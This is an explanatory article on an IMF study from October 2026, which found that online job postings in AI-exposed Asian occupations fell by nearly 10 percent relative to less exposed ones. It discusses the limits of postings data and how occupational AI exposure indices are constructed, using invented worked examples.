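# The IMF's October 2026 study of online job postings and hiring in AI-exposed occupations

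## What did the IMF publish in October 2026?

In October 2026, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published research on how artificial intelligence (AI) has affected employers' demand for new workers in Asia. The IMF is an organization of about 190 countries that monitors the world economy, advises governments on economic policy and lends to countries in financial trouble. The economists compared online job postings for occupations in which AI can do or assist much of the work, such as computer programming, with postings for occupations in which it can do little.

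After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, job postings for the more exposed occupations fell by nearly 10 percent relative to the less exposed ones. The gap opened in 2024 and 2025, then stopped growing even though AI systems kept improving. Employers increasingly asked for skills in using or building AI systems, especially in the occupations where hiring had weakened.

### The talk, the chapter and the blog posts

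The findings first reached the public on 12 October, when Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, presented "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of AI" at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. The Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026) covered the talk that afternoon. Judging by its report, Kirti compared programming with work that depends on human relationships, such as dealing with business partners and suppliers. Little changed in the first period after ChatGPT's release, but in 2024 and 2025 employers' demand for programming fell by about 10 percent relative to demand for relationship-based work. The report's headline paired this fall with Asia's need for 150 million more jobs.

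*IMF談亞洲徵才*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), lists two conclusions from Kirti's slides: demand had fallen by about 10 percent in work where AI is more useful, and employers still wanted people for that work as AI improved. Kirti called the continuing demand "the bigger story" and said that employers now want workers who can use AI to do more, according to *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, by Liu (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

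Three days later, on 15 October, the IMF released the study as chapter 2 of the *Regional Economic Outlook: Asia and Pacific*. The chapter's title, "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era", is almost the same as the talk's. The outlook is an annual report that mainly forecasts growth, which the IMF put at 4.8 percent for the region in 2026 and 4.4 percent in 2027. News coverage of the launch also focused on growth. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026), for example, led with the expected slowdown and the risks from an energy shock, a correction in the AI boom and rising bond yields.

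Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the Asia and Pacific Department, brought up the hiring result at the launch briefing. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) quotes him as describing "a negative effect" on hiring in jobs more exposed to AI, with employers' demand down 10 percent. He added that the effect had stabilized even as AI became more capable, "suggesting that AI is reshaping work more than eliminating it". That last claim is his interpretation of the measured fall and levelling off, which could have other explanations.

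Two posts on the IMF's blog accompanied the outlook. "Asia's Economic Resilience Amid Uncertainty: Can it be Sustained?", by Srinivasan and Alasdair Scott, covers the regional economy and briefly discusses the hiring result. "The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong", by the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), covers AI's effects on the world economy, from financial stability to cyberattacks. It puts the fall at "about 10 percent", attributes that figure to IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, and links to the regional outlook. Most of Georgieva's post consists of warnings and policy advice that do not depend on the job postings.

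These documents do not all carry the same authority. The previous year's edition of the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* (2025) attributes its projections and policy considerations to IMF staff and says they do not necessarily represent the views of the Executive Board or management. So "the IMF found" is shorthand for "economists on the IMF's staff found", though in this case the managing director has repeated the figure under her own name.

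The October study is also easy to confuse with *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF staff discussion note from January 2026 that draws on job vacancies too. Its main finding is that about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies requires at least one new skill, often in information technology or AI, and that the share in emerging economies is about half as large. The fall of nearly 10 percent comes from the October chapter and is unrelated to the one-in-ten figure.

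### Forty million postings or 700 million?

Sources give two very different sample sizes for the study. Jason Lee's *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean-language analysis of chapter 2, gives about 40 million online postings from 19 Asian economies, ranging from low-income to advanced, counted monthly up to April 2026. The same sample appears in webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, which links the fall of nearly 10 percent directly to those postings.

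Some descriptions of the study instead say it covers more than 700 million postings in 110 economies. In its coverage of Kirti's talk, bangkokbiznews connects the 700 million figure with the analysis of which AI skills employers want, but not with the 10 percent. It is unclear how this sample relates to the 40 million postings. The 40 million could be the Asian part of a worldwide collection, or what remained of a larger Asian collection after the economists discarded postings they could not use. The IMF's agenda entry for the talk, as 林 summarizes it, mentions a large volume of online vacancy data from Asia, which fits either possibility.

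The uncertainty matters little for the two findings about hiring, because both the relative decline and its stabilization rest on the Asian sample. Georgieva also presents the decline as a result for Asia and the Pacific. The finding that about 6 percent of firms ask for AI skills in their postings is for Asia too. It is harder to tell which sample produced the skills results that Kirti presented in Bangkok. One of them, according to bangkokbiznews' summary, is that demand for AI skills is twice as high in the most affected occupations as in others. That result may come from the 700 million postings.

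None of this supports a worldwide fall of 10 percent, though readers could infer one from Liu's article, which repeats Kirti's figure without naming a region and refers to the global labor market in its title. The figure pools 19 economies, so it does not describe any particular Asian country either. Lee notes that the chapter has no separate number for South Korea.

The IMF published the study in October 2026, but its job postings data end in April, so the finding that the decline has levelled off applies to the spring. The data don't cover the summer and autumn, when AI companies released several stronger models.

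### What fell by nearly 10 percent

An occupation is a type of work, such as accounting or nursing, while a job is one position with one employer. The IMF's economists assigned exposure by occupation, so every programming vacancy in the sample counts as highly exposed, whether or not the employer has any use for AI.

AI exposure is the degree to which AI can do or assist the work of an occupation. The economists took their scores from an existing IMF index, which rates occupations by how well AI can imitate the abilities they require. Exposed workers may gain or lose. A programmer whose software writes half the code may become more valuable to an employer or may no longer be needed. Georgieva cites earlier IMF research that found roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. According to Liu, she said at the Bangkok meetings that AI might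 augment, downgrade or eliminate these jobs. The 40 percent is therefore the share of jobs that AI could change in some way, and the 10 percent is not the part of a 40 percent forecast that has already come true.

The 10 percent figure is how much postings fell in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Quite different labor markets can produce the same number. In each of the three invented cases below, both groups start with 1,000 postings a month, and the more exposed group ends up 10 percent behind the other.

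| Invented case | Less exposed occupations | More exposed occupations | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady economy | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 900 | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90, or −10% |
| Growing economy | 1,000 → 1,200 | 1,000 → 1,080 | 1,080 ÷ 1,200 = 0.90, or −10% |
| Shrinking economy | 1,000 → 800 | 1,000 → 720 | 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90, or −10% |

In the growing economy, employers advertise more vacancies for programmers than before, but the relative decline is still 10 percent. In the shrinking one, postings for programmers have dropped by 28 percent, and most of that drop is unrelated to exposure. The IMF's estimate is more elaborate than a division of totals, since it compares occupations within the same country, industry and month, but it also measures the difference between two groups. It doesn't show whether hiring as a whole rose or fell.

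Programming is the standard example of an exposed occupation, which has led bangkokbiznews to mistakenly apply the 10 percent decline to programming work in particular. In the other accounts, the figure covers the whole group of more exposed occupations, including programming. Demand for programmers may have fallen by more or by less than 10 percent.

The stabilization refers to the same gap. Lee describes a line that drops by 10 percent and then runs flat, which means the more exposed occupations stopped falling further behind but did not regain what they had lost. The timing surprised the IMF's economists. They compared the postings with measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The decline appeared at about the time AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person an hour. AI has since progressed to tasks that take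 a day, and the decline has not deepened. If employers' demand had fallen in step with AI's abilities, the gap should have widened a good deal over that period.

The study measures demand for AI skills from the text of the postings, where employers list what they want from applicants. According to 林, Kirti sorted these skills into general familiarity with AI in everyday work, more specialized abilities, and the ability to combine AI with a company's internal data and knowledge. The specialized abilities include prompt engineering (writing instructions for an AI model) and work with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Employers have been asking for AI skills more often, most of all in the exposed occupations. But Lee reports that the IMF's economists judge that the decline in those occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities.

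The headline figure refers to job postings, and Lee and bangkokbiznews both warn against reading it to mean that 10 percent of jobs disappeared. A posting is a sign that an employer wants someone new, so the count does not include people who already have jobs. Suppose that an occupation employs 100,000 people and that employers normally advertise 10,000 vacancies in it each year. If those postings fall by 10 percent while postings elsewhere hold steady, there are 1,000 fewer. If each would have led to one hire, the occupation takes in 1,000 fewer newcomers that year, equal to 1 percent of its workforce, without any of the 100,000 necessarily losing a job.

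Georgieva writes in her post that there is so far "no apparent impact on the job market", but she also cites the 10 percent fall in demand. Srinivasan, on the same day, called the effect on hiring negative. These statements can all be true if "the job market" means total employment, because a modest drop in hiring for some occupations would barely change total employment at first, though it would change it more over time. Since postings reflect only new hiring, the IMF expects the effect to build slowly, according to Lee, and people trying to enter these occupations are likely to notice it first.

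## What can online job postings measure, and what do they miss?

An online job posting is an advertisement for a vacancy that an employer or recruiter publishes on the internet. Postings appear soon after an employer decides to recruit, so economists can use them to follow demand for workers month by month, even in countries with slow or patchy official statistics. But employers write postings to attract applicants, and each step in turning millions of them into statistics can introduce errors. Much hiring also happens without a posting.

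### From an advertisement to a row of data

Neither Lee nor the news report on webindia123 names the company that supplied the IMF's Asian postings. It may be Lightcast, a labor market research firm whose data IMF economists used in the January 2026 note *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* also uses Lightcast data. The January note covers six countries, none of them in Asia, but its annex explains how Lightcast produces its data. Any other supplier would face much the same problems.

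Suppose a bank in Manila wants to hire an analyst. It publishes an ad on its careers page and pays a job board to carry the same text. An aggregator, a site that gathers ads from other sites, then copies the ad, so one vacancy now has three ads.

Lightcast's software scans more than 220,000 websites, including company career pages and job boards. Its sources also include aggregators, according to *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog. When the software collects an ad, it first checks whether the ad is new. It then compares the job title, company, location and other details with those of postings from the last 60 days, because the same ad may appear in several places. If this works, three ads for the same job are counted as one posting.

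The software then standardizes the job title and company name, assigns an occupation and an industry, and works out the location, the pay, and the education and experience the employer wants. It also searches the text for skills on a fixed list. The bank's ad becomes a table row that lists Philippines, finance, March and data analyst, followed by skills such as statistics or prompt engineering. Economists can count these rows by country, industry and month, and give each one the AI exposure score of its occupation.

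Many of these labels are guesses. "Analyst" could mean someone who studies customers, shares or computer systems. A recruitment agency may leave out the name of the company it is hiring for, so the posting can't be traced to the real employer. Skills are also hard to label, because an ad that invites people to "join our AI-powered bank" mentions AI without asking applicants to know anything about it. Some researchers have people check the software's labels. *Skills That Pay*, an Asian Development Bank working paper that 林 summarizes, used a large language model to classify about 6 million postings from the job site Indeed, and two people reviewed a sample of the results.

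Random mistakes in assigning postings to occupations tend to make a real difference look smaller. For example, postings for exposed occupations might fall from 1,000 to 900 while postings for less exposed ones stay at 1,000. If the software put one posting in ten into the wrong group, the economists would count 910 postings in the exposed group and 990 in the other. They would report a relative decline of 8 percent instead of 10.

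Some information is missing from the data. Lightcast, for example, does not consistently identify remote jobs. Lee reports that the IMF economists allowed for the possibility of working from home in their October study. If they used Lightcast's data, they would have had to judge this from the occupation, because individual ads would not reliably show it.

### Postings, vacancies, hires and jobs

The IMF's data count ads for vacancies, which are positions that employers are trying to fill. When someone accepts a position, the employer has made a hire, and the job may last for decades after the ad has gone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) instead uses US payroll records, which count people in jobs.

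The number of ads can differ a lot from the number of hires. A company that takes on trainees once a year may publish one ad for fifty places, and if it cuts the intake to thirty, it still publishes one ad. Other ads lead to no hire because the employer may lose its budget, find nobody suitable or promote someone from inside. Some employers keep ads online just to collect résumés for later.

Removing duplicates helps when the same ad appears on different websites, but vacancies can still be miscounted. If the bank in Manila finds nobody and posts its ad again after ten weeks, the original falls outside the 60-day comparison, and one vacancy may be counted twice. A call center that advertises the same job in March and April may need two separate groups of people, but the second ad could be removed as a duplicate of the first.

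Reposting could also exaggerate a slowdown. When many programmers are looking for work, employers fill programming vacancies quickly and have less need to repost the ads. Postings would then fall by more than hires.

These measurement errors matter little to the IMF's result if they affect both groups of occupations in the same way over time, because a constant error cancels out when the groups are compared. If employers always advertise two programming jobs per ad, a 10 percent fall in programming vacancies still produces a 10 percent fall in ads.

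Changes in how employers recruit are a bigger problem. Suppose employers fill 1,000 programming jobs and 1,000 care jobs each year, and advertise 80 percent of the programming jobs online but only 30 percent of the care jobs. That makes 800 programming postings and 300 care postings. If a few care homes then start using job websites, and the share of care jobs advertised online rises to 33 percent, there will be 330 care postings. Programming postings will have fallen by 9 percent relative to care postings, even though employers are hiring as many programmers and care workers as before.

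Applicants can use AI to write and send large numbers of applications. A technology company that receives thousands of them may turn to referrals or headhunters instead of public ads. Postings for exposed occupations would then fall while hiring held steady, and AI would have caused that fall without replacing workers.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole 10 percent to changes in recruiting. Lee reports that postings for the two groups moved almost together before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If less exposed employers had been moving their recruiting online at a steady pace, the gap would probably have started to open earlier. To explain the whole gap, changes in recruiting would have had to start widening it in about 2024 and stop once it reached 10 percent. That is possible, and such changes may account for part of the decline, but a real fall in demand seems the simpler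 explanation for most of it.

### Whose hiring leaves no posting

According to Lee, online postings largely miss informal work, work in small businesses, and jobs people get through someone they know. Informal work is work outside labor regulation and social insurance, such as street vending, day labor on building sites, or unpaid help on a family farm. Nobody writes an ad for most of it. A small restaurant that needs a cook may put a sign in the window or ask its staff whether they know anyone.

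The January IMF note similarly warns that Lightcast's data lean toward formal, urban and higher-skill work. The problem is worse in emerging economies, where much of the workforce works informally or in agriculture. According to 林, *Skills That Pay* also cautions that online ads are more likely to come from formal, urban and digitally advanced employers. Its postings come from Australia, India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea, so the caution applies to both rich and poor parts of the region, though probably not equally.

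The October study's coverage is therefore probably best for highly exposed occupations. Programmers, accountants and marketing staff mostly work for employers that advertise online, while farm laborers and market traders, who do little work that AI can do, mostly don't. The less exposed group in the data therefore consists largely of workers whom formal employers recruit online, such as hospital nurses and hotel cooks. The study shows how demand for programmers changed compared with demand for those nurses and cooks, but it provides much less evidence about the rest of the less exposed workforce.

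It also makes results from poorer countries hard to interpret. Lee notes that the effect of AI still looks small in Asia's low-income economies, and that this could mean employers there use AI less or the postings capture less of their hiring. Telling these explanations apart would take another source, such as a household survey, which also covers jobs that were never advertised.

Job postings also miss positions that companies fill from inside. The January note points out that in countries where workers tend to stay with one employer for a long time and train there, vacancies may understate the demand for new skills. A company that teaches its accountants to use AI needs that skill as much as one that hires a specialist, but it doesn't post an ad.

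### Why 40 million postings do not solve the problem

A larger sample reduces random error. If economists drew 40,000 postings at random from all those online, they could estimate the share that mention AI to within about half a percentage point. With 40 million, the margin would shrink to less than a fiftieth of a point. But neither sample would include jobs that were never posted online, such as one a cook got through a cousin.

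Suppose employers make two thirds of their hires for exposed occupations through online ads and the rest through personal contacts. If hiring through ads falls by 10 percent and hiring through contacts doesn't change, total hiring for these occupations falls by 6.7 percent. If hiring through contacts instead falls by 20 percent, total hiring falls by 13.3 percent. The postings show a 10 percent decline in both cases, and collecting more of them would not reveal which case is true.

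The consulting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) sorts occupations into four equal groups by AI exposure. In mainland China, the most exposed group had around 4.6 million postings in 2025, more than any other group. PwC attributes this pattern to a limitation of Chinese job-postings data, so it is not good evidence that Chinese employers mostly want people for work that AI can do or assist. Collecting several million more ads from the same websites would not correct the limitation.

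Researchers can partly correct for a skewed mix of postings by giving more weight to underrepresented occupations. The January note did this for Brazil and South Africa, using employment figures from the International Labour Organization. In a hypothetical country, professionals make up 60 percent of postings but only 20 percent of workers. If 20 percent of professional postings and 2 percent of other postings ask for a new skill, the raw share of postings that ask for one is 12.8 percent. Weighting the postings to match the workforce lowers that share to 5.6 percent.

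In the January note, this reweighting lowered the share of postings that require new skills by about 3 percentage points in Brazil and roughly 10 in South Africa. Even in the advanced economies, the difference was about 2 points on average. Poor coverage explains only part of this difference. Occupations with high turnover have more vacancies for each worker, so the mix of vacancies would differ from the mix of jobs even if every employer advertised online. Reweighting also cannot add workers who are missing from the data. It makes ads for shop assistants count for more, but those ads still come from the chains that advertise online.

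Large economies with many job websites can also dominate a pooled sample. In a hypothetical region of two countries, one has 9 million postings and a relative decline of 12 percent, while the other has 1 million postings and no decline. The regional decline is close to 11 percent if every posting counts equally, but 6 percent if each country counts equally. Weighting countries by their number of workers could give a third figure. Neither Lee nor webindia123 mentions country weights for the IMF's figure, so it is unclear whether the fall of nearly 10 percent describes the typical Asian economy or mainly the few that produce the most postings.

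Only a very large sample makes it possible to compare occupations within the same country, industry and month, because such comparisons divide the data into many small groups. With 20 industries and seven years of monthly data, both numbers chosen only for illustration, 19 economies would give almost 32,000 groups. Forty million postings would average about 1,250 per group, while a sample of 40,000 would average only one or two. The actual postings are bound to be spread much less evenly.

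### How fewer hires turn into fewer jobs

If postings do track hiring, a 10 percent fall in postings takes years to have its full effect on employment. For example, an occupation might have 100,000 workers, of whom 20 percent leave each year, and employers might hire 20,000 people a year to replace them. Employers then permanently cut hiring by 10 percent, to 18,000 a year, while 20 percent of workers still leave each year.

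In the first year 20,000 people leave and 18,000 arrive, so 98,000 remain. In the second year 20 percent of those 98,000, or 19,600 people, leave and another 18,000 arrive, so 96,400 remain. The decline slows because 20 percent of a smaller workforce is fewer people.

| Time after the cut | Workers | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1 year | 98,000 | −2.0% |
| 2 years | 96,400 | −3.6% |
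| 3 years | 95,120 | −4.9% |
| 5 years | 93,277 | −6.7% |
| 10 years | 91,074 | −8.9% |
| Long run | 90,000 | −10.0% |

The workforce stops shrinking at 90,000, because the 20 percent of workers who then leave each year number 18,000, the same as employers now hire. After *t* years, employment has fallen by 10 × (1 − 0.8^*t*) percent, where 0.8 is the share of workers who stay from one year to the next.

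In this example, hiring drops once and then levels off, much like the line in the IMF's study, but employment keeps falling for years. Stable postings therefore do not mean that the effect on jobs has ended. Because the IMF's study shows a relative decline, the equivalent result would be a growing employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, if they have similar turnover.

Employment falls faster when more workers leave each year and need replacing. If 10 percent leave each year, employment is 1 percent lower after one year and 2.7 percent lower after three. If 40 percent leave, it is 4 percent lower after one year and 7.8 percent lower after three. In the long run, employment falls by 10 percent whatever the turnover rate.

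By April 2026, when the Asian data end, the occupation in the example would have lost perhaps 2 to 4 percent of its workers. If exposed occupations made up a third of all employment and the rest held steady, total employment would be around 1 percent lower, a loss that an ordinary year of economic growth could offset.

The example also assumes that people keep leaving at the same rate, but they may not. Many workers leave because they have found a better job elsewhere, so when employers advertise fewer positions, more people stay. If the share who leave each year drops from 20 to 18 percent, 18,000 people leave, 18,000 arrive, and the occupation still has 100,000 workers. Postings would fall by 10 percent and newcomers would find it harder to get in, but employment would not change.

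## How is an occupation's exposure to AI measured?

According to Lee, the study's exposure scores are based on an index from *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023). The paper contains two scores. The plain score measures how much the abilities an occupation requires overlap with what AI can do. The adjusted score lowers it where the conditions of the work make AI more likely to support people than to replace them.

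### From AI applications to an exposure score

Three US researchers, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, published the plain score in 2021 as the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. They started with ten AI applications, including translation, image recognition and text creation, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. They used crowdsourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for instance, has a rating of 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI is the sum of its ten ratings.

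The researchers then moved from abilities to occupations with the help of O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. O*NET rates how common each ability is in an occupation and how much it matters there. The index uses both ratings as weights:

AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ (Aₖⱼ × Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ)

*i* is the occupation and *j* is one of the 52 abilities. A is the ability's exposure, and *k* stands for the ten AI applications whose ratings go into it. L and I are the ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation, and Σⱼ means adding up over all the abilities. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the result an average, so an occupation does not score higher just because it demands many abilities.

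In a simplified example with two abilities and invented numbers, written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity an exposure of 2. For a clerk, the weights (prevalence times importance) are 20 for written comprehension and 5 for dexterity, so the score is (6 × 20 + 2 × 5) ÷ 25, or 5.2. For a mechanic, the weights are reversed and the score is 2.8.

The index only ranks occupations against one another, so the clerk's score of 5.2 does not mean that AI can do 52 percent of the clerk's work. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. The index also does not show whether exposure is good or bad for the worker.

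### Adjusting for complementarity

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar plain exposure scores, since both mostly read, listen, talk and reason. But software can easily take over a telemarketer's main duties, such as describing products and recording customers' details. A trial lawyer has to persuade a jury in person and take responsibility for the outcome, so AI is more likely to assist the lawyer. Complementarity is the degree to which an occupation's conditions favor AI supporting workers over replacing them.

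Pizzinelli and colleagues measure complementarity with a number they call θ (theta). They picked the 11 contexts they considered most relevant from O*NET's 57 "work contexts", which describe the physical and social conditions of a job. They sorted these into five groups and added a sixth component for the education, training and experience an occupation requires. Each context has a value from 0 to 100, with automation reversed so that a low degree of automation counts as high complementarity. They averaged the contexts within each group, then averaged the six components and divided the result by 100.

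The values below are invented, but they follow the paper's description of the two occupations.

| Component | What goes into it | Lawyer | Telemarketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking | 80 | 20 |
| Responsibility | For outcomes, for other people's health | 50 | 20 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, physical closeness to others | 30 | 30 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | 80 | 50 |
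| Routine | Low automation, unstructured work | 80 | 50 |
| Skills | Education, training and experience | 100 | 40 |
| θ (average ÷ 100) | | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The adjusted score, C-AIOE, is the plain score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as complementarity rises:

C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))

θₘᵢₙ is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. It is 0.31, and it belongs to hand cutters and trimmers, whose plain and adjusted scores are therefore the same. If the lawyer and the telemarketer both have a plain score of 5.0, the lawyer's adjusted score is 5.0 × (1 − 0.39), or 3.05, and the telemarketer's is 5.0 × (1 − 0.04), or 4.80. Equal exposure has turned into a large difference in the estimated risk of replacement.

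The adjustment lowers an occupation's plain score by at most 47 percent, the reduction for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who have the highest complementarity (0.78). The median occupation has a complementarity of 0.58, and its score falls by 27 percent. Among broad groups, the scores of managers and professionals drop the most relative to others, while clerical workers, who are highly exposed but have low complementarity, have the highest adjusted scores.

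Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of contexts and weights was a judgment call. Because the six components count equally, one step up O*NET's five-step training scale raises θ by about 0.03, the same as a 60-point rise in the score for consequences of errors. They recalculated θ six times, leaving out one component each time, and concluded that none had an excessive influence. θ is therefore reasonably stable, but that doesn't show that high complementarity protects workers' jobs. They note that workers who lack the skills to use AI could find fewer openings even in a highly complementary occupation.

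Employment data provide a more direct test of the measure. European Central Bank staff used the IMF paper to sort US occupations by their risk of substitution, in an analysis republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Since 2019, employment has grown less in the high-risk occupations than in the low-risk ones, and the gap has widened faster since ChatGPT's release. This suggests that the score reflects a real risk of substitution, although the gap began to open before ChatGPT and may partly reflect other differences between the occupations.

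### Which score did the IMF use, and where did it draw the line?

Neither Lee nor webindia123 says whether the October 2026 study used the plain or the adjusted score. Lee describes a score based on how well AI can imitate human abilities, which fits the plain version.

Kirti's contrast between programming and relationship-based work, which 林 also reports, fits the adjusted score better than the plain one. Managers and professionals do much of the relationship-based work, and the plain score rates managers about as exposed as clerks. The adjustment takes face-to-face contact into account and would rate managers as less exposed. This is weak evidence, though, because Kirti may just have wanted an example the audience would follow.

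Earlier IMF work does not settle the matter, because it used both exposure and complementarity. Hennig and Khan (2025) reported the two separately in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies*, and *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* singled out occupations with high exposure and low complementarity.

The choice of score affects how to interpret the fall of nearly 10 percent, because that average could combine a steep fall for some workers with no fall for others. The plain score would put both lawyers and telemarketers in the more exposed group. If half of that group's postings were for occupations with low complementarity, and those postings fell by 20 percent while the rest did not change, the group's total postings would fall by 10 percent.

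The adjusted score would move some highly complementary occupations, where AI might raise demand for workers, into the less exposed group. Suppose postings in the more exposed group fell from 1,000 to 945 while those in the less exposed group rose from 1,000 to 1,050. The relative decline would again be 10 percent, but nearly half of it would come from growth in the less exposed group.

Holding exposure constant makes it easier to isolate the risk of replacement. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu, compares US occupations that have similar exposure to generative AI but differ in how vulnerable they are to substitution.

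The accounts of the IMF's study also omit the cutoff between more and less exposed occupations. Pizzinelli and colleagues split occupations at the median, so half count as highly exposed. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, by Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, instead compares the most exposed quarter of US occupations with the rest.

Such choices can change the headline number even when the labor market is the same. In a hypothetical economy, occupations are ranked by exposure and divided into quarters, each with 1,000 postings. Postings then fall to 820 in the most exposed quarter and stay the same in the others. With a cutoff at the median, postings in the more exposed half fall from 2,000 to 1,820, a decline of 9 percent relative to the less exposed half, while with a cutoff at the top quarter, the relative decline is 18 percent. The IMF's economists may instead have used the exposure scores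 without dividing occupations into groups. In that case, the 10 percent would be the difference between occupations a chosen distance apart on the scale.

### Ratings compared with records of actual use

The AIOE is one of many exposure scores. Most measure what AI could do, but their definitions differ. Pizzinelli and colleagues describe an index by Eloundou and colleagues that counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time it takes. Another index, by Webb, compares descriptions of tasks with those of AI patents.

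The International Labour Organization (ILO) and Poland's National Research Institute (NASK) built an index from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. It combines a survey of 1,640 workers with experts' checks and ratings by generative AI (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend*). The index records the average of each occupation's task scores and how much they vary. An occupation with five tasks that all score 0.5 has the same average as one whose tasks score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. But the second has two tasks that AI can barely do, so the employer probably still needs a person, who can leave the first two tasks to AI. Measuring variation is therefore another way to distinguish jobs that AI could support from jobs it could replace. It uses the tasks themselves, whereas θ uses the context in which the work is done. Pizzinelli and colleagues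 consider the task approach too narrow, partly because it is hard to say which tasks AI can perform without supervision.

Other exposure scores are based on records of how people use AI. Researchers match requests to work tasks, such as correcting a spreadsheet or drafting a contract, and then identify the occupations that involve those tasks. Liberty Street Economics classified US occupations using data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Cerina and colleagues also tied their exposure measure to usage. These scores can be updated as people find new uses for AI, but the records may come from only one company's customers, and heavy use does not show whether AI is helping workers or replacing them. It is also hard to distinguish a student asking a chatbot to debug homework from a programmer doing paid work.

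In 2025 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, reviewed twelve indices of AI exposure. According to Gmyrek and colleagues' summary of the review, scores varied widely with the task data, how researchers measured AI's abilities, and how they linked the two. The indices for generative AI consistently ranked clerical, professional and managerial occupations as the most exposed. A study comparing programmers with farm laborers would therefore probably get similar results with any of these indices, but one comparing nurses with shop managers might not.

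The differences are larger when researchers turn scores into shares of exposed jobs. Using the ILO's index, Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 32 percent of employment in high-income economies is in exposed occupations, while the IMF research that Georgieva cites gives about 60 percent for advanced economies. The estimates differ partly because the ILO's index covers only generative AI and uses its own thresholds.

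Pizzinelli and colleagues found in 2023 that the plain AIOE, the IMF's choice, correlated positively with most other indices, including a version of the AIOE that counts only language models. The exception was an index by Briggs and Kodnani, which correlated negatively with it. Pizzinelli and colleagues had to reconstruct that index from a written description, without the original data, so the negative correlation may come from the reconstruction.

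Ratings and records of use can differ most where workers have little access to AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found in worldwide usage data that AI use in developing economies is largely limited to a small group of professionals. They identify language as one barrier, since AI spreads less easily in developing countries where English is not an official language. An accountant in such a country has the same rated exposure as one in Singapore, but may never have used AI.

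For this reason, some researchers distinguish exposure from adoption. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, group US workers by exposure and by adoption, using separate data for each. An ILO (2026) brief on Southeast Asia also considers both occupational exposure and patterns of AI adoption. The IMF's score measures only exposure, so a small effect in a low-scoring occupation needs a different explanation from a small effect in a country that hardly uses AI.

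### Is the score out of date?

The ratings behind the AIOE predate ChatGPT. They cover what Felten and colleagues call "narrow" AI, software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. This includes language models and image generators but not systems that act autonomously or combine AI with robots, so today's AI agents fit the definition poorly. The index also weights the ten applications equally, so image recognition counts as much as text creation, even though language models have probably changed office work far more than image recognition has since 2022.

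An exposure score's age matters less for ranking occupations than for measuring how exposed each one is. If AI had become twice as good at everything, every score would be too low, but the order would be the same. An old score also has an advantage over usage records from 2025. Its makers fixed it before ChatGPT's release, so they could not have labeled occupations as exposed after seeing where hiring fell. Random errors in the old ranking, such as mislabeled postings, would tend to make the measured gap too small.

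An outdated score is more of a problem for the finding that the decline levelled off, because newer AI may have begun to affect occupations that the index places in the less exposed group. Suppose postings for more exposed occupations first fall from 1,000 to 900, while the others stay at 1,000. More capable AI then cuts both groups by another 5 percent, to 855 and 950. The relative decline is still 10 percent, although AI's total effect on hiring has grown. Updating the score as AI improves could reveal this, because the newly affected occupations would move into the more exposed group.

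Complementarity may become outdated sooner than exposure. Pizzinelli and colleagues expect that as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, it could replace workers even in jobs with high responsibility and long training, which would make the concept somewhat less useful. They allow for this by showing how the results change when the adjustment gets a different weight, but researchers still have to choose which weight to use.

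### Do US job descriptions fit work in Asia?

O*NET surveys describe work in the United States. To use them elsewhere, Pizzinelli and colleagues convert the US occupation codes to an international classification and assume that an occupation's key tasks are the same everywhere. They defend this assumption by noting that workers who use different equipment are often classified in different occupations. For example, a worker in a factory with few machines counts as a manufacturing laborer, while one who runs machines counts as a machine operator.

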